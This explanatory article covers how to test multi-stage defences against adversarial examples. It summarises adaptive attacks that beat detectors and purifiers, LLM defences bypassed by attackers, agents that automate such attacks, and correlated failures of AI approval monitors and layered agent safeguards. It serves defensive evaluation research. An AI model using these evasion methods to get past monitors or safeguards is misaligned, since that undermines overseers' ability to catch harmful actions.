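# Testing multi-stage defences against adversarial examples with adaptive and cycling attacks

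## What are adversarial examples, and what is a multi-stage defence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon. The practical worry is security, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions malicious files that pass a malware classifier and road signs that a self-driving car misreads.

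Many defences chain several components, or stages. One stage may clean the input, another may classify it, and a third may screen it for signs of tampering. A defence is multi-stage if an attack must get a single input past every stage to defeat it.

### The definition and the perturbation budget

Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and y for its correct label. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

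d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where d measures how far apart the two inputs are. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, researchers most often measure distance by the maximum-change norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. The budget therefore caps each value separately, and the attacker may spend it in full on every value at once. A common alternative, ℓ2, is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

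The usual budget in this literature is ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't fall below 0. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Changes this small should leave the correct label unchanged.

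Real attackers don't have to respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this model of the attacker highly limited. They defend it as a well-defined minimum, because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

The definition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label t and needs f(x′) = t. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe targeted attacks as roughly an order of magnitude harder, so the success rate of one kind can't be used to predict the success rate of the other.

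### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can compute anything the defender can. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and relies on the system's outputs, which may include the probability of each label or only the top label. The number of queries may also be limited. A black-box attacker can estimate gradients from repeated queries, or train a substitute model and attack that, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on another.

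An attacker may know some stages of a defence and not others. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three cases for a classifier guarded by a detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters. Serious evaluations assume perfect knowledge, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. An attack that ignores the defence tends to make it look stronger than it is. The defender may still keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

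### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularised its standard form, which has four parts.

1. Choose a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.
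2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the input. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights; here the weights stay fixed, and the gradient shows which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value.

The attacker then repeats parts 2 to 4, often for tens or hundreds of rounds. In symbols, each round computes

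xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))),

where Π is the projection. For the maximum-change norm it amounts to clipping each value to the range from x − ε to x + ε. A targeted attack uses the loss for the label t and steps downhill.

A classifier with two inputs illustrates the arithmetic. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂, and it outputs A when s is positive and B otherwise. The original input is (0.50, 0.85), with a score of 0.15 and the correct label A. The budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04. The attack uses L = −s, which rises as the score falls. The gradient of L is (−2, +1), with signs (−1, +1), so every step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.04 each.

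| Round | Input | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.85) | 0.15 | A |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.89) | 0.03 | A |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.93) | −0.09 | B |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.95) | −0.15 | B |

The attack succeeds in round 2. In round 3 the raw step leads to (0.38, 0.97), which is 0.12 away from the original in each value. The projection moves it back to (0.40, 0.95), at the edge of the budget, and further rounds change nothing.

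Each full step moves the score by 0.04 × (2 + 1) = 0.12, because the two inputs' contributions add up. An image has thousands of inputs, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues based the fast gradient sign method on this observation. The attack uses the whole budget in one step, which is enough for a linear model because its gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, and PGD is stronger because it recomputes the gradient after every small step.

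Testers usually run PGD several times, each time from a random point inside the budget. For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested single networks, with no detector and no step to clean the input first.

### The stages and how they combine

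Purification is meant to remove an adversarial change before the input reaches the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known recent example. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise. It adds a little noise to the incoming image, enough in principle to mask the attacker's pattern, and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

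The classifier is also a stage. It may be an ordinary network or one hardened by adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly.

A detector screens inputs and rejects suspicious ones. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to the inner layers of a classifier and trained it to output the probability that the input was adversarial. Other detectors compute a statistic and compare it with a threshold.

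Some defences add randomness or run the model more than once. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines several. One discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Another compares the classifier's scores on an input with its scores on noisy copies and rejects the input if they differ too much. A third takes a majority vote among three networks that compute at different numerical precision. When a defence is random, the same input can fail on the first attempt and succeed on the second. One of these defences used so much noise that the model mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, and an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image until it got past the defence.

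Designers arrange stages in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, a stage can change what the next one receives. If p is a purifier, the classifier works on p(x′), and the attacker needs f(p(x′)) ≠ y, so the perturbation must still cause a misclassification after the purifier has altered it. The alteration can be large. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals. Purification with a standard diffusion model raised this distance from about 1.08 to 3.64, which is hard to reconcile with the intuitive view that purification restores the clean image.

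Stages arranged in parallel work on the same input, and the defence compares or combines their results. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) runs one classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and rejects the input if the predictions differ by more than a threshold. Many designs mix the two arrangements. For example, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) first uses detectors to reject inputs that look unlike normal data. A "reformer" then moves the remaining inputs closer to normal data and passes them to the classifier.

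For a classifier f with a detector g, let g(x′) be negative when the detector accepts the input. Bryniarski and colleagues then write success for a targeted attack as

f(x′) = t and g(x′) < 0,

with x′ inside the budget as before. The same x′ must meet both conditions. An attacker who holds one image that fools the classifier and a different image that passes the detector has achieved nothing.

Suppose the two-input example also has a detector that rejects any input with x₂ above 0.90. After round 1 the input passes the detector, but the classifier still answers A. From round 2 onwards the classifier answers B, but the detector rejects the input. No round of the attack meets both conditions, although the point (0.40, 0.88) does. It lies inside the budget, has a score of −0.08 (class B) and passes the detector. The attack missed it because its loss did not include the detector, and a tester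 who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the defence withstands PGD. Including both stages in the attack is harder than it looks, and one remedy is to switch between them during the search.

### Measures of success

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under attack. Strictly, an input counts only if no permitted change would cause an error, but computing that exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Testers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still handles correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. The bound can be loose. According to Liu and Wei, DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but two later re-evaluations found about 46%.

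RobustBench tightens the bound with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary model. Most models on the leaderboard are single hardened classifiers. Croce and colleagues exclude models with random components because standard attacks handle them badly and because robust accuracy means something different when a model's answer varies from run to run. Many multi-stage defences are therefore ineligible for the leaderboard and need a separate test.

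Attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the whole defence. When a detector is present, an attempt that fools the classifier but triggers the detector counts as a failure.

Evaluating a detector requires two further measures. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags. It depends on a threshold that the defender sets. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give attacked images lower suspicion scores than clean ones.

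A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags every input catches every attack. Two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10 had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks. AUC is not a good substitute, because it gives weight to thresholds that no operator could use. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Bryniarski and colleagues instead report the attack's success rate with the detector set to a false-positive rate of 5%. A success rate of 94% at that setting could mean that every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6% of them, or that 94% fooled the classifier and the detector caught none.

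Even a 5% false positive rate can be too high for a detector. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for every adversarial image.

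## Why does a fixed set of attacks overstate a defence's strength?

A static attack is one that existed before the defence or that the tester chose without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test, using knowledge of how it works. Defences that do well against static attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones, mainly because robustness means withstanding every input within the perturbation budget, while a test covers only the inputs its search reaches.

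### Upper and lower bounds

Testers can't try every permitted image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who follows the gradient may reach it in a few steps.

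An attack searches the permitted versions of an image for one that the classifier gets wrong. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed an error. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry in computer security generally. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure.

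Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester counts an image as broken when any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose that one attack breaks 30 of 100 images, another breaks 25, and 15 images fall to both. Separately, the attacks give bounds of 70% and 75%. Together they break 40 images, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend this way of counting. Adding attacks helps only if they fail on different images, and ten variants of PGD may all fail on the same ones.

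Only a proof can give a lower bound above zero on a defence's robust accuracy. Some defences come with such a proof, called a certificate, that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer on a given image. One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most frequent answer. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the sizes it certifies are typically smaller than those of changes too faint to see, and the method needs a lot of computation. A certificate covers only the images for which it has been computed. For a multi-stage defence without a proof, true robust accuracy could lie anywhere from zero to the lowest figure any attack has produced.

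### The order of moves

Attackers can study a deployed defence before they choose what to do. A static test reverses this order, because the developer knows the attack while designing the defence. Suppose that there are two possible defences and two possible attacks, with these robust accuracies:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Defence 2 | 10% | 80% |

If the test uses only one attack, the developer can choose the defence that scores 80% against it, which is defence 1 for attack 1 and defence 2 for attack 2. An attacker who chooses after the developer can reduce either defence's score to 10%.

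Even without meaning to, anyone who tries several designs and keeps the one that scores best against a fixed attack will tend to select for designs that exploit flaws in that attack, as well as for real robustness. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to changing a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places so that it shifts them by 14. The change defeats the existing method of decryption, but the attacker only has to shift back by 14. Tramèr and colleagues state the general point as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that blocks it.

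Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified. This is also the order in which real attacks happen. Only the threat model, meaning the attacker's stated goals, knowledge and abilities, limits the attack. If the developer later changes the defence, the new version has to be attacked too.

The rule that only the key may be secret goes back to the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it in 1883. The reason for the rule is that a user can quickly replace a stolen key, while a leaked design exposes every system that uses it.

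According to Carlini and colleagues, anything that a defence keeps secret must be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet both conditions, but a single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### Ten detectors in 2017

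Carlini and Wagner tested this argument on ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial examples. Their attack searched for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label, so they judged each detector by how much it increased the average ℓ2 distance the attacker needed.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector existed, because the new attack was stronger than the ones in the original papers. Metzen and colleagues' detector, for example, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their attacks and also flagged 28% of clean images.

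They then attacked with full knowledge of the detectors, which required a loss that covered both stages. For several detectors they treated rejection as one more class. Let max Z be the classifier's highest class score and D the detector's score, which is positive when the detector rejects the input. The extra class receives the score

(D + 1) × max Z.

If max Z is 10 and D is 0.2, the extra class, which stands for rejection, scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.3, it scores 7 and loses. An attack on this enlarged classifier succeeds only if the chosen label outscores every other label and the rejection class.

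Against attacks that took the detectors into account, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of attacks designed without knowledge of it. When the attack was designed to evade it, every attempt succeeded, and the average change needed to an image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

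Some detectors relied on quirks of the data or of a particular attack. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found a statistical difference between clean and adversarial MNIST images. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in clean digits but which existing attacks made slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such borders. Another detector flagged images whose internal representation looked unusual for their class, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked less unusual by this measure than the originals.

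Adapting an attack can take more than one attempt. One detector ran the network 30 times, switching off random units each time (dropout), and flagged inputs on which the outputs varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the extra-class attack. Carlini and Wagner then left the detector's score out of the loss. They fixed several random choices of units and searched for an image that fooled all the resulting networks at once, so that the outputs would agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped at the first adaptive attack would have reported a much stronger defence.

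A test should match the security claim, and real attackers may not have full access to the model. A spammer, for example, rarely has the spam filter's weights. If a developer claims security only against attackers who can't see the model, Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack with full access doesn't refute the claim.

But keeping these detectors secret protected them very little. Carlini and Wagner also simulated attackers with limited knowledge, who trained their own copy of the detector on separate data. These attackers succeeded 98% of the time against the MNIST detector that had caught 98.5%, with an average change of 5.3. The same kind of attack on an undefended network needed 5.1. Not having the exact model more than doubled the change the attacker needed, but adding the detector increased it by only 4%.

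A developer can still make the narrower claim that the defence holds against attackers for as long as they lack certain information. Testing that claim still requires an adaptive attack, built from whatever such attackers could know. A test against an attacker unaware of the defence is not enough. Carlini and Wagner included one only to show that some detectors failed even then. They have since said they regret not making this explicit, and they ask others not to cite their paper in support of such tests.

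### Hidden gradients in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a formal proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design prevents an attack such as PGD from getting a useful gradient. A stage that rounds values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A random stage has a different gradient on every run. A stage that repeats a computation many times can make the gradient vanish or explode. In all three cases, PGD may fail to find adversarial examples even if they still exist.

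Using substitutes for the missing gradients, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. These are some of the results at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which recodes each pixel value as a string of bits (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
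| PixelDefend, a purification stage (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |

A strong adaptive attack doesn't reduce every defence's accuracy to zero. The seventh defence, a purifier for MNIST, kept an accuracy of 55%. The other two of the nine, both forms of adversarial training, did not hide gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed robustness. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10, more than thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training did.

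The developers of the resizing defence had considered an attack over many more of its random patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". This raises a second objection, that a defence that can be broken may still be worth having if breaking it takes a lot of computation. Cryptography offers some support for this, since most ciphers would fall to an attacker with unlimited computing power and are secure in practice because no attacker has enough.

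The computing time these defences added to an attack was far below that scale. The perturbation budget doesn't limit computing time, and Athalye and colleagues say that a defence is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Forcing an attacker to make larger changes to an image is a more substantial gain. The dropout detector increased the required change about fivefold on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they tested that they hadn't completely broken, although the altered images still looked unchanged to a person. A developer can fairly claim that a defence multiplies the visible change, queries or computing time an attacker needs by some factor. But that factor must be measured with the best adaptive attack available, because the resizing defence seemed prohibitively hard to break when it was tested only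 with static attacks.

### Thirteen defences and their adaptive tests in 2020

Developers took up the advice. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the newer defences were robust, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. By their accounts of the individual papers, ten had included an adaptive test.

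They defeated or weakened all thirteen with techniques that other researchers had already published. In most cases, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a model without the defence. Developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results. The table gives results for five defences, all on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 except where noted.

| Defence | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy | Main change to the attack |
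|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All: each layer keeps only its largest values (with adversarial training) | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged the gradient over thousands of nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes: each network predicts one bit of a code for the label | 57% | under 5% | Removed numerically unstable steps and changed the loss |
| Ensemble diversity: several networks, trained to differ (budget 0.01) | 48% | 0% | Used more and larger steps, then a different kind of attack |
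| Mixup inference: averages answers over blends with other images | about 57% | 44% | Computed gradients through the blending step |
| ME-Net: discards random pixels and reconstructs the image (with adversarial training) | 50% | 32% | Averaged the gradient over the random choices |

A common fault was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence. ME-Net's developers reused one that had worked against similar purifiers. They restarted it several times but didn't average over the random pixel choices at each step, so each step followed a gradient valid for only one choice. The developers of mixup inference ran several attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which is unlikely to produce a working attack when each one has failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the blending step itself, and almost all of the apparent gain over the undefended model's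 42.5% accuracy disappeared.

Other tests stopped the attack too early. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defence used only 10 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 10% by running 250 steps, and to 7% by repeating the attack three times from different starting points. They then reduced accuracy to zero with repeated runs of a different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. The original paper had listed many attacks, but three of them were closely related and so were likely to fail together.

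The hardest fault to notice is a loss that doesn't track success. Consider a defence that takes a majority vote among three networks, and suppose for simplicity that there are only two labels. An attacker might try to raise the average probability that the networks give to the wrong label:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image P | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | correct |
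| Image Q | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.38 | wrong |

P scores higher on this loss, although only Q defeats the defence. Even a perfect search for the highest average could therefore fail. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. They knowingly used one as a first attempt against a real three-network defence, and it still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. When an attack with an inconsistent loss fails, though, the failure is only weak evidence that the defence is strong.

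Tramèr and colleagues draw seven pieces of advice from the thirteen cases:

- Keep the attack simple. Start with ordinary gradient descent and add to it only when it fails, because the causes of failure are easier to find in a simple attack.
- Attack the whole defence, or something very close to it. The developers of one defence, which compressed images before classifying them, had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the bare classifier. When the attack included the compression step, it needed to change about 15 pixels, the same as for an undefended network.
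- Look for the parts that matter. One classifier added up four quantities to score each label, and only one of them made much difference to the answer.
- Choose an objective that makes the search easier. It can help to aim at each wrong label in turn, or to imitate the network's internal response to an ordinary image of another class.
- Use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding.
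- Try different search methods, with enough steps and restarts. Methods that use only the model's outputs sometimes do better than gradients.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, use a strong adaptive attack to generate the training examples. ME-Net's combined version ended up at 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone exceeds 40%.

They warn against treating this advice as a template, since no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

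### Standard tests and automated attackers

Fixed tests remain the norm for single hardened classifiers. Bunzel writes that a new robust model is usually evaluated by its accuracy on clean images and under a standard attack such as AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four components: two versions of PGD, a method that looks for the nearest misclassified input, and a random search called Square Attack. The first three rely on gradients, so a stage that hides gradients can weaken them all. Square Attack needs no gradients, but Carlini and colleagues found that methods of this type did poorly against randomised models. A defence that hides its gradients and behaves randomly could therefore do well against all four without being robust.

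Some developers now acknowledge this limit. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76% accuracy for a randomised defence on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, and accuracy fell each time the number of steps increased. It also reports results from a version of AutoAttack for random models, but says that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figures.

The mistake has also reappeared in neighbouring fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Developers had changed the gradients that the attacks depend on but kept testing with the same attacks and settings. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information. Defences for language models have had a similar problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues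 (2025) bypassed twelve of them, most more than 90% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack's developers had tested their automated attack on four of the defences in that study, and it only partly broke two that hand-built attacks broke completely. That conclusion is now too strong, because AI agents can break some published defences. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues gave language-model agents a description of each defence and its code, and asked them to produce adversarial examples against it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of those in researchers' original code.

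In *Claudini* (2026), agents went further by devising new algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than thirty existing methods. An agent that reads the defence before attacking can adapt its attack, so it is not a static test even if the same agent is run on every defence. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* used models from 2025 or earlier, so the 37% probably understates what current agents can do.

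## Why can the strength of the whole not be calculated from its stages?

The usual case for layering is based on multiplying the miss rates of the stages. If two stages each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both, and a third such stage would reduce the figure to 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this argument and notes that the result needs correcting where the stages don't fail independently. Their failures often aren't independent, and an attacker who adapts to the defence can make even a corrected figure useless.

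*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) multiplies the miss rates of four layers in a proposed defence of government chatbots. The rates are 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, which gives a combined miss rate of 0.045%. Patil estimated these rates from the literature instead of measuring them, and warns that the first three layers all depend on interpreting a conversation's meaning, so one attack might get past all three. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, those three layers would together miss 15% of attacks. Multiplying by the fourth layer's 5% would then give a combined miss rate of 0.75%, about 17 times the original estimate.

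### The formula for two stages

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of a given set of inputs that two stages miss. The share that both miss is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. To see why, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both stages miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and a score of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

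For two stages that each miss 10%, the square root comes to 0.09:

| Correlation ρ | Both stages miss |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

With ρ = 0.5, the second stage removes 45% of the attacks that got past the first, instead of the 90% that multiplication promises.

The correlation between two stages' misses can reach 1 only if both stages have the same miss rate. If p₁ is the smaller rate and p₂ the larger, the maximum is √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))). For miss rates of 10% and 40% this is 0.41, and at that correlation the weaker stage misses everything that the stronger one misses. If the two miss rates were equal, a correlation of 0.41 would mean that the misses only partly overlap.

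*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often pairs of defences both missed a dangerous action, using 560 actions an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a database. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. The share missed by both was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying the two rates. But two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% together let 5.2% through, where multiplication predicts 1.1%. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses.

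A stage's own miss rate also poorly predicted how much the stage added to the whole defence. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

### Why separately built stages fail together

Stages can fail together even if their developers never communicate and share no code. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that programs written by separate teams can fail together because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews this explanation.

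Suppose a defence has two stages and 10% of inputs are hard. Each stage misses 91% of the hard inputs and 1% of the easy ones, so it misses 10% overall. Suppose also that the stages fail independently on any given input. Both stages then miss 83% (0.91²) of the hard inputs and 0.01% of the easy ones, or 8.3% of all inputs, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives 1%. The difference equals the variance, across inputs, of the probability that a stage misses, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

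In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that failures are independent by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if the assumption were true.

Different inputs may be hard for stages that work differently. The variance is then replaced by the covariance between how hard inputs are for each stage, which can be negative. When it is negative, two stages fail together less often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify assuming this for a real system.

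### What changes when the attacker adapts

The three numbers in the formula describe a particular collection of inputs, and an attacker can submit a different collection. If two stages both miss one input in a thousand, an attacker who finds such an input can submit it every time. The formula still holds for the inputs submitted, but both miss rates are now 100%, so the values measured earlier no longer apply.

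The correlation between stages' failures on ordinary inputs may not show which stages an attacker can defeat together. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) compared 66 pairs of monitors and found that failing together on unattacked items barely predicted being fooled together under attack (rank correlation 0.135).

The formula also assumes that both stages receive the same input. A stage that follows a purifier receives purified images, so its miss rate on unpurified images may be irrelevant.

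### Three quantities that look alike

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that testers can easily confuse. For images, a case is an original image and an input is one altered version of it.

- **Co-vulnerability** concerns cases. A tester attacks each stage separately, with an attack tuned to that stage, and asks whether the same cases fall. The successful inputs may differ from stage to stage.
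- **Co-failure** concerns inputs. The tester gives both stages the same inputs and asks whether they miss the same ones. The correlation formula applies to this quantity.
- **The residual** is the share of cases on which an attacker defeats the assembled chain.

None of these determines another. Take 100 images and a pool of two altered versions of each, 200 inputs in all, and compare five imaginary chains of two stages:

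| Chain | Cases lost by both stages when attacked separately | Correlation of misses on the pool | Cases lost by the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stage 1 misses one version of each image and stage 2 misses the other; no permitted version beats both | 100% | −1 | 0% |
| B: the stages treat the pool as in A, but each image has a further version, outside the pool, that beats both | 100% | −1 | 100% |
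| C: both stages miss the same one of each image's two versions | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| D: both stages miss both versions of a single image and nothing else | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| E: a purified classifier loses every case and a detector loses none, but purification removes the traces that the detector needs | 0% | undefined | 100% |

Chains A and B give identical results when a tester attacks their stages separately and compares them on the pool, but A is unbreakable and B fails on every image. In C and D, the stages always fail together, on every image in C but only one in D. In E, the detector catches every attack when it examines the original input and none when it examines the purified input. Its correlation with the other stage is undefined because it never misses when tested alone.

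If the stages all examine the same unaltered input, an input that beats the chain also beats each stage. A perfect search could therefore never beat the chain on a case that one of its stages withstands. Real searches sometimes miss a successful attack by chance, so the measured residual can exceed the overlap of the stages' separate results even when no stage alters the input.

### Combined image defences in 2017

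In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combinations of image defences with full knowledge of how the defences worked, and all three failed. The first was feature squeezing, which checks an image against simplified copies. The second combined a general classifier with specialists that each covered only some of the classes, and treated disagreement as a sign of attack. The third combined three detectors from separate papers and rejected an image if any of them did.

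The table gives the average ℓ2 change that the attacks needed:

| Combination | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing (MNIST) | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing (CIFAR-10) | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists (MNIST) | 1.38 | not applicable | 2.50 |
| Three detectors (CIFAR-10) | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing as a whole seemed easier to beat than its colour-reduction stage alone. This is probably an artefact of the search for adversarial examples. If an image passes the combined check, the classifier gives similar answers before and after colour reduction, so the image will usually beat that stage alone as well. Colour reduction provides no useful gradient, and the attack on it probably missed solutions with smaller changes to the image. A calculation based on the measured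 strengths of several stages would include errors like this one.

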